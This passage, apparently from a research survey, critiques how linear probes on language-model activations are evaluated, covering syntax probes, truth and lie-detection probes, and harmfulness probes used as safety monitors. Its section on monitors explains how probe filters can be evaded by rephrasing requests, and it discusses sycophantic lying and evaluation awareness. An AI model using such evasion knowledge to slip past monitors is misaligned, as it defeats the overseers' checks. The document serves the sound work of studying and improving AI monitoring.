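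They add that even a near-perfect score would not show deep knowledge of syntax. Their probes predict links without direction or type, and a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of that kind. Nonce words also leave word order unchanged, so a probe can still do fairly well by linking nearby words. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, measured this bias by inserting adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words lowered a structural probe's accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 40 points.

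### Real words in odd places

The test uses nonce words to break the associations of meaning between words, but using them also changes at least two other things. A nonce word has no established grammatical pattern (a reader knows that "devour" needs an object, but not whether "blick" does), and it gives the model unfamiliar tokens to process.

*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) uses real words to break associations of meaning. It replaces a content word with another that has appeared in the same grammatical context, which means the same part of speech, the same link to the word it depends on and the same kinds of dependents. "She knows great food and dining experiences" becomes "She solicits Swedish election and rabbit outlets". In English, this changed about 38% of all tokens, a total that includes function words and punctuation. Annotators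 judged 78% of a small English sample grammatical, compared with 36% for an older method that ignored the links between words.

Their probe predicts links with a direction and a type. The table shows the drop, in percentage points, in the share of words whose link goes to the right place. The last row shows the perceptron probe's drop on nonce words.

| Replacement words in English test sentences | Model | Loss |
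|---|---|---|
| Real words from the same grammatical context | mBERT (multilingual BERT) | 3.8 |
| Real words from the same grammatical context | mGPT (a multilingual GPT) | 5.5 |
| Real words from the same grammatical context | RoBERTa | 3.6 |
| Real words from the same grammatical context | GPT-2 | 3.6 |
| Real words matched mainly by part of speech | mBERT | 8.2 |
| Nonce words matched by part of speech and form | average of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa | 15.4 |

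Comparing 15.4 with the first four rows suggests that strange tokens cause two thirds to three quarters of the drop. But Maudslay and Cotterell matched words only by part of speech and form, so some of their nonce verbs probably ended up with too many or too few objects for any real verb. The fifth row is therefore a closer comparison. On that comparison, strange tokens would account for about 7 of the 15.4 points, just under half.

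Even that estimate is rough, because the two studies used different probes, different model versions and different ways of handling words that the model splits into pieces. Arps and colleagues averaged the vectors of the pieces, while Maudslay and Cotterell used only the first. If a model splits "provicated" into "pro", "vic" and "ated", the ending that marks it as a verb is in the last piece. BERT can use that ending when it computes the vector for "pro", but GPT-2 reads from left to right and computes that vector before it reaches "ated". This may partly explain why GPT-2 did so badly. To measure the effect of strange tokens properly, researchers would have to run the same probe and model on both kinds of sentence.

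Diego-Simón and colleagues found that, in ordinary sentences, a word's probability given the preceding words had little or no effect on the accuracy of structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT. Improbability alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy on nonce words. Unfamiliarity may also contribute, because a nonce word may lack the kind of vector that the model learned in pretraining for even an unexpected real word. The small transformers discussed earlier had the same problem, and their activations for new nouns were nearly identical. Failure on nonce words is weak evidence against a model until researchers have checked that it can tell those words apart.

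In the study by Arps and colleagues, a baseline probe used mBERT's input vectors, which carry no information about a word's neighbours. Its score fell from 45.6% to 42.1% when real words appeared in odd places, while the score of a probe on mBERT's middle layers fell from 74.2% to 70.4%. The middle-layer probe led the baseline by 28.6 points on ordinary sentences and 28.3 on nonsensical ones. In English at least, mBERT's gain from processing words in context hardly depends on whether the sentence makes sense. The losses were larger in Arabic, at 7.3 points for mBERT and 12.6 for mGPT.

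### What a matched pair cancels

The two sentences in a matched pair differ in the property but have the same length, the same topic and most of the same words. Examples are the earlier sentences about dogs that "like" or "likes" to jump, and "The cats licked themselves" versus "The cats licked itself".

Researchers can check such pairs by probing the activations just before the sentences differ in grammaticality. Li and Kim fitted probes one word before the error. These probes' accuracy ranged from 2.6 points below to 1.7 points above that of probes trained on shuffled labels. The probes that succeeded later in the sentence were therefore not detecting a difference that existed before the error. The implausible sentences still consist of real words, and Li and Kim leave tests with nonce words to future work.

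Cancelling the shared features also makes the task easier, so accuracy on pairs can exaggerate how well a score separates the two classes. Suppose three grammatical sentences score 3, 6 and 9, and their ungrammatical partners score 2, 5 and 8. The grammatical sentence scores higher in every pair. But when each grammatical sentence is compared with every ungrammatical one, it scores higher in only six of the nine comparisons, which is an AUROC (also called AUC) of 0.67.

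The difference can be large. On pairs like the one about the cats, Wang and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B's sentence probabilities ordered 99% of them correctly but had an AUC of only 0.65. Their probe ordered 98% correctly and had an AUC of 0.93. The two methods are about equally accurate on pairs, but only the probe comes close to a common standard for different sentences. A study with matched pairs should therefore report both pair accuracy and AUC.

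Wang and colleagues also tested the reverse contrast, using the plausibility pairs on which their probe did worse than sentence probability. For example, "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle" are both grammatical, so a grammaticality probe should barely distinguish between them. Changing the target property and a rival property, such as plausibility, one at a time shows whether the probe responds to each.

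### Objects that nearly qualify

Mathematics is well suited to matched contrasts because its definitions leave no doubt about the right label. A group, for instance, is a set with an associative operation, an identity element and an inverse for every element. The integers form a group under addition, and so do the six ways of rearranging three objects, called $S_3$. The integers are also an abelian group, meaning that the order in which two elements are combined never changes the result. $S_3$ isn't abelian, because doing the same two rearrangements in the opposite order can give a different arrangement.

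In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics*, Gangloff (2026) uses "near miss" for an object that meets the definition of a broader structure but not of the one in question. For example, $S_3$ is a group but not an abelian group. Gangloff wrote 2,604 statements about 18 objects, 264 of them about near misses. The statements used six phrasings, each with a positive form ("$S_3$ is an abelian group") and a negative one ("$S_3$ is not an abelian group"). Gangloff tested the 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, an open reasoning model.

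Gangloff trained a linear probe to classify statements as true or false from the last token's activation. To test it on abelian groups, Gangloff trained it only on statements about other structures, so it couldn't have learned from its labels which objects are abelian groups. The AUC covers only genuine instances and near misses, excluding easy cases where the object has nothing to do with the structure. For comparison, Gangloff trained the same kind of probe on word counts.

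| Test | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, one structure held out | about 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| AUC, one object held out | about 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Minimal comparisons right, out of 72 | 66 or 68, depending on the layer | 72 | not reported |

The 72 minimal comparisons come from six contrasts, such as the integers versus $S_3$ for "abelian group", each written in six phrasings and two forms. The probe gets a comparison right if it gives the true statement a higher probability than the false one. The two statements differ only in the object, so the probe cannot tell them apart by the phrasing or the structure's name.

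The word-count figure of 0.20 is well below the 0.50 that a probe would score if it had learned nothing. It means the probe ranked true statements below false ones about four times out of five. A probe that relied only on the word "not" could produce this result. Most pairings of object and structure in the full set are mismatches, including algebraic objects paired with types of graph, so a statement with "not" is usually true. Among the statements that count towards the AUC, however, genuine instances outnumber near misses, and for an instance the statement with "not" is false. With four instances to every near miss, such a probe would have an AUC of exactly 0.20.

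The gap between 0.98 and 0.20 therefore overstates the advantage of the activations, and 0.50 or 0.58 is a fairer reference point. A linear probe on word counts was also almost certain to fail, because it adds up one number for each word, while the truth of these statements depends on how the object, the structure and "not" combine. Its failure still shows that vocabulary alone isn't enough to tell which statements are true.

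### Topic without truth

Gangloff mainly studied concept vectors, and the same contrasts show how these differ from the truth probe. A concept vector for "abelian group" is the average activation at the end of texts about abelian groups, minus the average for texts about all the concepts in the study. Researchers use such vectors to measure how strongly a text expresses a concept.

Texts about $S_3$ scored higher on the vector for "abelian group" than texts about the integers. Gangloff attributes this to $S_3$ being the standard first example of a group where order matters, so texts about it discuss that property. The vector reflects a text's topic, which in this case gives the wrong answer. It also gave nearly the same score to "the integers are a field" and "the integers are not a field". More generally, concept vectors reflected how closely two structures are related, but not which includes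 the other. Word statistics from the same texts did equally well.

Gangloff got better results with a different set of texts, questions such as "Is $S_3$ an abelian group?". Gangloff read the activation at the object's name and subtracted the average for objects that don't belong to the structure from the average for those that do. The resulting direction separated members from non-members in ordinary texts with an AUC between 0.73 and 0.89, but it got at most two of the six minimal contrasts right on those same texts. There were only six contrasts, and the criterion was strict, since one counted as right only if the difference was statistically clear. Even so, the direction failed on most of the cases where the non-member is closely related, which the AUC alone did not reveal.

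### What the truth probe might still be using

The truth probe's 72 correct comparisons are six contrasts, each worded in twelve ways. In all six, the object that qualifies also belongs to more of the listed structures than the object that doesn't. The integers belong to six of the eight algebraic structures and $S_3$ to three. A probe could get all 72 comparisons right by reading how many structures an object belongs to and reversing its answer for "not".

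Gangloff ran two checks that rule out knowledge of the object alone as an explanation for the results. The first replaced each activation with the average over all structures for the same object, phrasing and form, which removes information about the structure. A probe trained on these averages had an AUC of 0.41–0.43. The second compared only statements about the same object, with that object held out of training. The AUC was 0.90–0.91 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger one, compared with 0.72 for word statistics.

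A probe might also add two simple cues, the breadth of the structure (how many objects belong to it) and the number of structures the object belongs to, which is harder to rule out. Four statements would rule this out. The integers are an integral domain but not a division ring, because dividing one integer by another doesn't always give an integer. The quaternions, a kind of four-part number, are a division ring but not an integral domain, because the order of multiplication matters. As with the mismatched word pairs, a score that adds one number for the object and one for the structure can't put both true pairings above both false ones. Gangloff's data already contain all four statements, and scoring them separately would be easy.

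Gangloff also held out structures and objects in separate tests. When "tree" is the held-out structure, the training set still includes statements about whether the same objects are forests, a closely related graph type. In the contrast for "tree", one object is both a tree and a forest and the other is neither, so copying the label from "forest" gives the right answer. Holding out the object and the structure together would prevent this, as it did in the noun-compound tests where both nouns were new.

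None of these changes would show how the model arrives at its answer. The 18 objects are standard examples, and algebra textbooks often mention that $S_3$ isn't abelian. The model may recall such facts from pretraining instead of working them out from definitions, and the probe would do equally well either way. The probe's success on unseen structures shows that the model marks true and false statements similarly across structures. To test whether the model can apply a definition, a researcher could invent a small group, give its operation table in the prompt, and ask whether the group is abelian. It is abelian exactly when the table is symmetric about its diagonal.

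## Truth and harmfulness probes tested on other datasets

Gangloff's truth probe covered only mathematics. When truth and harmfulness probes are tested on other datasets, their success depends heavily on which dataset the researcher picks. Other researchers have drawn wider conclusions from probes that learn truth on one subject and then work on another. If a probe trained on statements about cities also separates true from false statements about Spanish vocabulary, it can't be relying on shared words, so a general representation of truth seems the natural explanation. Harmfulness probes that recognise dangerous requests from a new collection can be interpreted the same way.

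### Negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) published an early truth probe for language models. They trained small neural networks on activations from statements about five subjects and tested them on a sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA-30B. Their probes correctly classified 81–83% of statements about scientific facts after training only on other subjects. But the probes correctly classified only 37–41% of negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

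About half of the negated statements are true, so a probe that guessed at random would get about half of them right. This probe scored 37%, so its answers tended to be reversed. In the training data, statements that matched a thing with a property it has, such as a city with its country, were nearly always true, but negating such a statement makes it false.

Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts to the training set, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to 53–60%. The probes could learn the effect of "not" from the company statements, but the added facts made the negated facts harder to classify, because each test statement now had a near-identical training statement with the opposite label. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had found a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training sets. They also expect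 more negated examples to produce better probes.

### Training on opposites

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested that remedy on Llama-2 with simple templated statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They suggest that a probe trained only on plain statements may pick up "close association", such as that between Beijing and China. This association correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Training on both plain and negated statements removes this correlation, as the added items did in the toy case with coloured shapes.

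On the two larger Llama-2 models, every type of probe that Marks and Tegmark trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements correctly classified over 95% of statements about Spanish translations. To check whether wording could explain such transfers, *How High Is 0.6?* trained classifiers on words and letter sequences alone. The table compares the accuracy of these classifiers with that of the probes.

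| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, plain only | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The top two rows rule out shared wording as the explanation. In the last row, the wording classifier got everything wrong because a high first number makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. The 13B model's probe did almost as badly, so it had apparently learned which number is larger rather than whether the statement is true.

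The wording classifier scored 0.35 in the third row because it memorised pairs of cities and countries, and the negated set repeats every pair with the opposite label. The 70B model's probe scored about the same, much worse than the 13B model's. This is a clear exception to Marks and Tegmark's finding that probes usually transfer better in larger models.

True statements also tend to be more probable as text. For the Spanish translations, truth and Llama-2-70B's log probability have a correlation of 0.95, so a probe that tracked only probability could also do well on them. For the negated translations, the correlation is −0.89, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in" and to the correct translation after "does not mean". The 0.96 and 0.99 in the second row are therefore much better evidence that a probe tracks truth. As a further control,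 Marks and Tegmark trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on the plain translations and worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability conflict.

The statements in Marks and Tegmark's own datasets are all simple and uncontroversial. As they acknowledge, a probe for what people commonly believe would therefore give the same answers as a probe for truth.

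### Two directions for truth

In 2024, Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation for the failures on negation in *Truth is Universal*. They hold that plain and negated statements share one truth direction and differ along another. Write $\tau = +1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $p = +1$ for a plain statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

$$h = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

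where $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $t_G$ is the general truth direction and $t_P$ is a direction that reverses under negation. The product $\tau p$ is $+1$ for "Paris is in France" and also for "Paris is not in France", so $t_P$ behaves like Marks and Tegmark's association feature. It is also the XOR of truth and negation, which connects this account to the earlier argument about XORs.

A probe that uses the difference between the average true and average false activations learns the direction $t_G + t_P$ when trained on plain statements, but true and false negated statements differ along $t_G - t_P$. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles and have lengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the formula from that argument gives the margin $m$ on negated statements relative to training. When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, $m$ is negative and the probe labels true negated statements as false and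 false ones as true. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$. Bürger and colleagues' classifier separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

The balance between the two directions seems to change from layer to layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports probes that separate plain factual statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, the same probes have an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions, so they rank almost every true statement below the false ones, but in the middle layers they transfer well. Marks and Tegmark found a similar sequence in Llama-2-13B, where the directions for plain and negated statements about cities were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. These stages correspond to $m$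 near −1, 0 and +1. A transfer result from a single layer, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about the model as a whole.

### What recovering 80% of the accuracy means

*How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) compared about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using eight ways of fitting a probe, 18 datasets and ten layers. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy on datasets they weren't trained on. The best probe was trained on matching articles to their topics and recovered 92.8% of the accuracy on average.

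Recovered accuracy is a probe's accuracy divided by that of the best probe trained directly on the test dataset. The post gives 99.3% as the reference for one dataset, so recovering 80% there means about 79% correct. But if the best direct probe gets only 62.5% on a yes-or-no dataset, recovering 80% means 50% correct, the same as random guessing. When a reader raised this problem, the author replied that the reference accuracies had looked sensible, but the post doesn't list them. Subtracting chance accuracy from both figures before dividing would avoid the problem.

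For most datasets, the probe also only had to score the correct answer above the wrong answers to the same question, which is easier than judging one statement at a time. The grammaticality studies showed that a method can order nearly all matched pairs correctly and still separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences are not matched.

The post also tests the probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It concludes that 94.6% of the probes with over 80% recovered accuracy measure something beyond the likelihood of a statement. In the discussion, the author doubts that TruthfulQA can separate truth from what people think is true.

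### Several training datasets at once

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained only on TruthfulQA had AUCs of just 0.39–0.66 on three other datasets of questions and claims, and about 0.50 for the small GPT-2 models. With newer models, probes trained on three datasets and tested on a held-out one did much better. For Mistral-7B, the AUC rose by 42 points on one dataset and 33 on another. The GPT-2 models gained at most about 5 points, but they differ from the others in both size and training, so the cause is unclear.

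Given the AUC gains, a probe's failure after training on a single dataset shouldn't count as proof that the model has no shared truth direction. But the gains don't show that training on several datasets will always be enough, because the left-out dataset may still resemble one of those used for training.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes for five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B transferred well to one another but failed to detect either sycophantic lying, where the model agrees with a user's false claim, or lying in a setting that inverts the usual expectation of honesty. A probe trained on lying in that setting had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, well below chance.

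Training on all the types at once gave high scores on every dataset, and the paper concludes that general truth directions exist. This result shows how well one direction can fit datasets that are all represented in training. A probe with thousands of weights may fit several datasets and still fail on a new one, so leaving a dataset out is the stricter test. The paper also found better transfer between sycophancy and the other types in base models than in chat models, which suggests that the later training moves the sycophancy direction away from the others.

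Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe one way a language model could come to represent truth even though its training only rewards predicting text. They trained a one-layer transformer on text where true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of text will predict the next statement better. Their transformer first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly. A direction learned this way would track what reliable texts assert, which makes Marks and Tegmark's worry about common beliefs more pressing.

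### Correct answers in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps and often reach several intermediate answers before the final one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on the activations at each intermediate answer to predict whether that answer was correct. The table gives AUCs for an 8-billion-parameter model. GSM8K, MATH and AIME contain mathematics problems, with AIME the hardest, and KnowLogic contains logic problems.

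| Training set | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The MATH probe scores low on the logic problems, but only 0.04 below a probe trained on them, which scores only 0.67. On AIME, the KnowLogic probe slightly beats a probe trained on AIME itself, which scores 0.80.

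Calibration, the match between a probe's predicted probabilities and the actual share of correct answers, transferred much less well. On AIME, the average gap was about 0.10 for a probe trained on AIME and 0.25–0.31 for probes trained on other datasets. A probe can therefore rank answers usefully on new problems while its probabilities are far off, which would mislead anyone who acts on a fixed probability threshold.

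The probes could also owe part of their AUC to recognising easy problems, which a model more often answers correctly. They predicted correctness fairly well even before the model had written the answer. One tenth of the way through a segment of reasoning, their accuracy was only 14 points below its peak of 79%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the activations encode whether an upcoming answer will be correct, but a signal of difficulty would also be available early. Comparing right and wrong intermediate answers to the same problem would remove difficulty as a cue.

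*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) balances its labels so that features of the answer alone carry no information about the target. This prevents a related shortcut, in which a probe succeeds by learning which answers tend to be right regardless of the question.

### The prompt behind the direction

The wording of the training prompts can change a probe's direction even when the concept stays the same. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured this for evaluation awareness, a model's sensitivity to signs that someone is testing it. Noël wrote six prompts that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, then paired each test prompt with each ordinary-use prompt, making 36 pairs with identical task text. For each pair, the direction was the difference between the average activations under the two prompts.

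Directions from the same pair of prompts but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs of prompts averaged 0.37. That average includes pairs that share one prompt, and Noël's breakdown of the variance implies about 0.27 for pairs that share none. Unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would have a much lower similarity, so the prompts have something in common, but most of each direction is specific to the prompts that produced it.

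The choice of prompt pair also changed the apparent relationship between the probe's score and model size. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, their correlation was +0.94 with one pair and −0.82 with another, although both pairs contained the same test announcement. A researcher who tried only one pair could have concluded that the score generally rises with model size in language models, or that it generally falls.

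A high score on the standard test set was weak evidence, because a classifier given only word counts had an AUROC of 0.993 on it. Word counts were enough because most items in one class are multiple-choice questions and those in the other are requests from real users. Noël did not run the experiment on truth, but Marks and Tegmark's main probe also takes a difference between two averages. Varying the prompts would show how much of a truth direction comes from the template.

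### Harmful requests that look harmless

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that developers might use to stop a model from answering dangerous requests. Using seven language models, they trained each probe on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and one collection of malicious requests. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out items from the same sources. They then tested the probes on two other collections of malicious requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, and on Dolly, another set of harmless requests.

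Each new collection contains only one class, so the probe's accuracy on it determines the share of requests that the probe classified as malicious. The table shows this share for two of the models.

| Malicious training set | Model | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | Llama-3.1-8B | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| BeaverTailsEval | Llama-3.1-70B | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
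| ForbiddenQuestions | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | Llama-3.1-70B | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

In the last row, the probe flagged harmless requests more than ten times as often as malicious ones. A badly placed threshold could explain why a probe misses most malicious requests, but not why it flags harmless ones more often. In six of the seven models, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged Dolly requests more often than HarmBench requests.

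A likely reason is the form of the requests. Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of commands ("Write...", "Give..."), while ForbiddenQuestions consists mostly of questions. A probe that had learned to classify questions as malicious and commands as harmless would do almost perfectly in training and fail on HarmBench and AdvBench. If the probe learned this rule, these two collections contain many conflict items with respect to form.

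Wang and colleagues argue that the probes rely on such surface patterns. They trained classifiers on counts of single words and short word sequences (n-grams), which reached 84–100% accuracy, mostly above 95%. But this comparison used only held-out items from the training sources. It shows that a high score on those items doesn't require any grasp of harm, but it doesn't show that the probes used the same cues as the n-gram classifiers. Testing that would require running both on the new datasets and comparing which items they get wrong.

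Word counts can transfer too, so the outcome isn't obvious in advance. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a word-based classifier trained to guess users' age group from conversations written by one language model was 88% accurate on conversations written by another, where the most common group made up only 25%. If n-gram classifiers had also done well on HarmBench, the probes' failure would have been more striking.

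In a second experiment, GPT-4o made malicious requests harmless while keeping their sentence patterns, so that, for example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63–92% of the rewritten requests as malicious. After GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions into different sentence patterns, the probes classified 83–100% of them correctly.

The bread result is strong evidence that these probes were not tracking harm. Each rewritten request closely resembles a malicious one, often from the probe's own training set, and no harmless training item had a similar form. The recovery after paraphrasing is less informative, because a probe that classifies every unfamiliar form as harmless would also score 100% on harmless paraphrases, and these probes did classify most of HarmBench as harmless. Paraphrasing the original malicious requests in the same way would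 have shown whether the probes could still detect harm.

None of this shows that the language models lack a concept of harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models correctly classified 96.5–99.8% of HarmBench and AdvBench, and at least 99.8% of the harmless sets. The models could therefore make the distinction on the same items where the probes failed. Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion and attribute the failures to the probes.

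They go too far, however, in calling shallow learning "inherent to the probing paradigm". They saw the same failures with other classifiers and layers, but they trained every probe on one harmless and one malicious source, which differed in form as well as harm. Adding the bread requests to the harmless items and malicious commands to the harmful ones would break the link between form and harm. If a probe trained this way still failed on another collection, the case against probing would be much stronger. The direct test also added a question about harm that the probes' inputs didn't contain, so the relevant information may not be in the activations until someone asks.

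### Unfamiliar wording and pretraining text

The transfer tests so far all use items that are new to the probe, but many of those items, such as the Spanish translations, are probably familiar to the language model. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) instead varied how familiar the statements were to the model. They changed the surface of true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have"), negation and translation into French and Spanish. They trained and tested a new probe on each altered set, so if true and false statements became harder to separate, the cause had to be in the activations, not in a mismatch between the probe's training and test data.

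On the original statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B had AUCs of at least 0.96. The AUC fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the text less predictable to the model. It fell about as steeply for questions the model answered correctly in a standard test as for the full set. Haller and colleagues conclude that the separation of true from false statements depends on how closely they resemble the pretraining text. If so, the routing would occur in the language model rather than in the probe.

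But familiarity does not explain some of the results well. Gemma-3-4B showed almost no decline. Translation barely affected how predictable the text was, yet it reduced the AUC more than the other changes did. Topics with more predictable wording were not more robust to alteration. The alterations may also have damaged the input in ways unrelated to familiarity. A typo can split a name into pieces that no longer identify the person, and unusual word order changes the last word, which is where the probes took their activations. The researchers also chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, so a signal that had moved to another layer would count as lost.

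Negation had no effect on these probes, which seems to contradict Levinstein and Herrmann. The two results are consistent if true and false negated statements are separable along a different direction from plain ones. A probe retrained on negated statements would find that direction, but one trained only on plain statements would not. Retraining can therefore show that information survives a change to the statements, but not that the model represents truth the same way before and after the change.

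Haller and colleagues mostly measured familiarity by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the words of a text. For the OLMo models, which were trained on the public Dolma corpus, they also counted how often each six-token sequence in a statement occurs in that corpus. The two measures correlated at −0.69 across versions of the dataset, and the AUC fell as statements became less familiar by either measure.

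Such a search can prove that a statement is not new to the model by finding its exact words in the training text. Finding no match shows only that the wording is new, because the corpus may contain the same fact in other words or another language. Averages can also mislead. If one phrase in a statement occurs 6,000 times and the other two sequences never occur, the average is 2,000, the same as for a statement whose three sequences each occur 2,000 times. The common phrase might be part of a template such as "The city of", whose frequency doesn't show whether the model has seen the fact.

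An open corpus could be used more directly, by counting how often the true and false versions of each statement appear. Labelling the more frequent version true gives a familiarity baseline. Misconceptions that appear more often than their corrections are conflict items, because this baseline gets them wrong. If a truth probe still gets them right, the frequency of the exact wording can't explain those answers.

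### Monitors that don't track the property

A probe can be useful even if its accuracy comes partly from shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to stop reasoning models once an intermediate answer looked reliable, which reduced the amount of generated text by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. If the probe partly detects easy problems, stopping early on them still saves computation.

Anyone using a monitor needs to know how often it errs on the inputs it will receive. Suppose a harmfulness probe catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 requests in a million are malicious, it will catch 90 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. That would be intolerable if every alarm blocked a user, but acceptable if each alarm only sent the request to a slower and more accurate check. If the probe's catch rate fell to the 0.5% in the table above, it would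 be nearly worthless, and testing it on held-out items from its training sources would not reveal the drop.

Scores should therefore be broken down by the errors that matter. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained a sycophancy probe on replies to users who assert a belief. In 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, the user is right and the reply honestly agrees. A probe that detects only agreement would get these conflict items wrong, so a monitor using it would flag every honest agreement as sycophantic. With equal class sizes, its overall accuracy would still be 85.5%, because it would classify every sycophantic reply and 71% of the others correctly.

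Known error rates also become outdated when users adapt. Someone who discovers that a filter passes commands and blocks questions can rephrase a question as a command. A team that relies on such a probe needs to measure its error rates on labelled samples of the team's own recent traffic, including attempts to get around the filter, and repeat the measurement as the traffic changes.

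## Probes tested on new combinations and deeper structures

A truth or harmfulness probe assigns one property to a whole statement or request. A compositional claim is stronger, because it requires the probe's output to depend on the parts of the input and on how they combine. Probes that detect the words "Alice", "Bob", "France" and "Peru" give the same output for "Alice is from France, Bob is from Peru" and "Alice is from Peru, Bob is from France", so they can't show who is from where. The missing information is called binding. "Alice" is bound to "France" in the first text and to "Peru" in the second.

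Adding one number for each name and one for each country can't match names to countries, for the same reason that linear word-pair classifiers couldn't match "cat" with "animal". The problem is harder here because the correct pairing changes from text to text. The words "Alice" and "France" alone don't determine whether they belong together, so the information has to come from how the language model processed them in context.

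One way to store this information in a single vector is to give every word a role:

$$h = \sum_r B_r f_r,$$

where $f_r$ is the vector of the word that fills role $r$, such as subject or object, and the matrix $B_r$ marks the role. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" then have different vectors, even though both are sums over the same words. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports accurate linear probes for the subject, verb and object of a sentence, and shows that such probes can be constructed from a filler–role representation of this kind. Success on a new sentence may still require only familiar words in familiar roles. Testing for what Hadley called strong systematicity would require a word that had never been a subject in training.

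### Reading propositions from activations

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used separate tools to detect words and to bind them. They worked with Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each text describes two people and gives each person's country, favourite food and occupation, so a complete answer consists of six propositions, such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

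The word detectors are linear probes. To get a vector for each of 16 countries, the researchers averaged the activations of tokens that name the country and subtracted the average over all countries. The detector labels a token with the country whose vector has the highest dot product with the token's activation, or with "none" if no dot product exceeds a threshold. Similar detectors cover 60 names, 41 foods and 14 occupations.

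To measure binding, Feng and colleagues assumed that an activation is the sum of a part for the word and a part that records which other words it belongs with. They took texts such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore." and shifted the activations so that the binding parts of the two people became identical, and likewise those of the two countries. The model then had to guess who lived where, giving the correct country a probability of about 0.5. Next, they considered pushing the first name in a direction $x$ and the first country in a direction $y$, with opposite pushes for the second pair. If the probability of the correct answer rises, $x$ and $y$ bind the two words together. The second derivatives of this probability form a matrix that describes the effect for every pair of directions. Keeping its 50 strongest directions out of 5,120 gives the similarity

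$$d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_s^\top U S^2 U^\top Z_t,$$

where $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ are the activations of two tokens, $U$ contains the directions and $S$ their strengths. The complete method, called a propositional probe, finds all the names and attributes in a text and assigns each attribute to the name with the highest similarity.

Feng and colleagues trained the word detectors on sentences built from a fixed template. For the tests, GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote template texts as short stories and translated the stories into Spanish. The table shows how often the probe got all six propositions right, and the overlap between its answer and the correct one, which is the number of propositions in both divided by the number in either.

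| Text | Probe, all six right | Probe, overlap | Same word detectors with random binding directions, overlap | Asking the model, all six right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 0.99 | 0.33 | 100% |
| Stories | 55% | 0.90 | 0.32 | 93% |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 0.78 | 0.29 | 40% |

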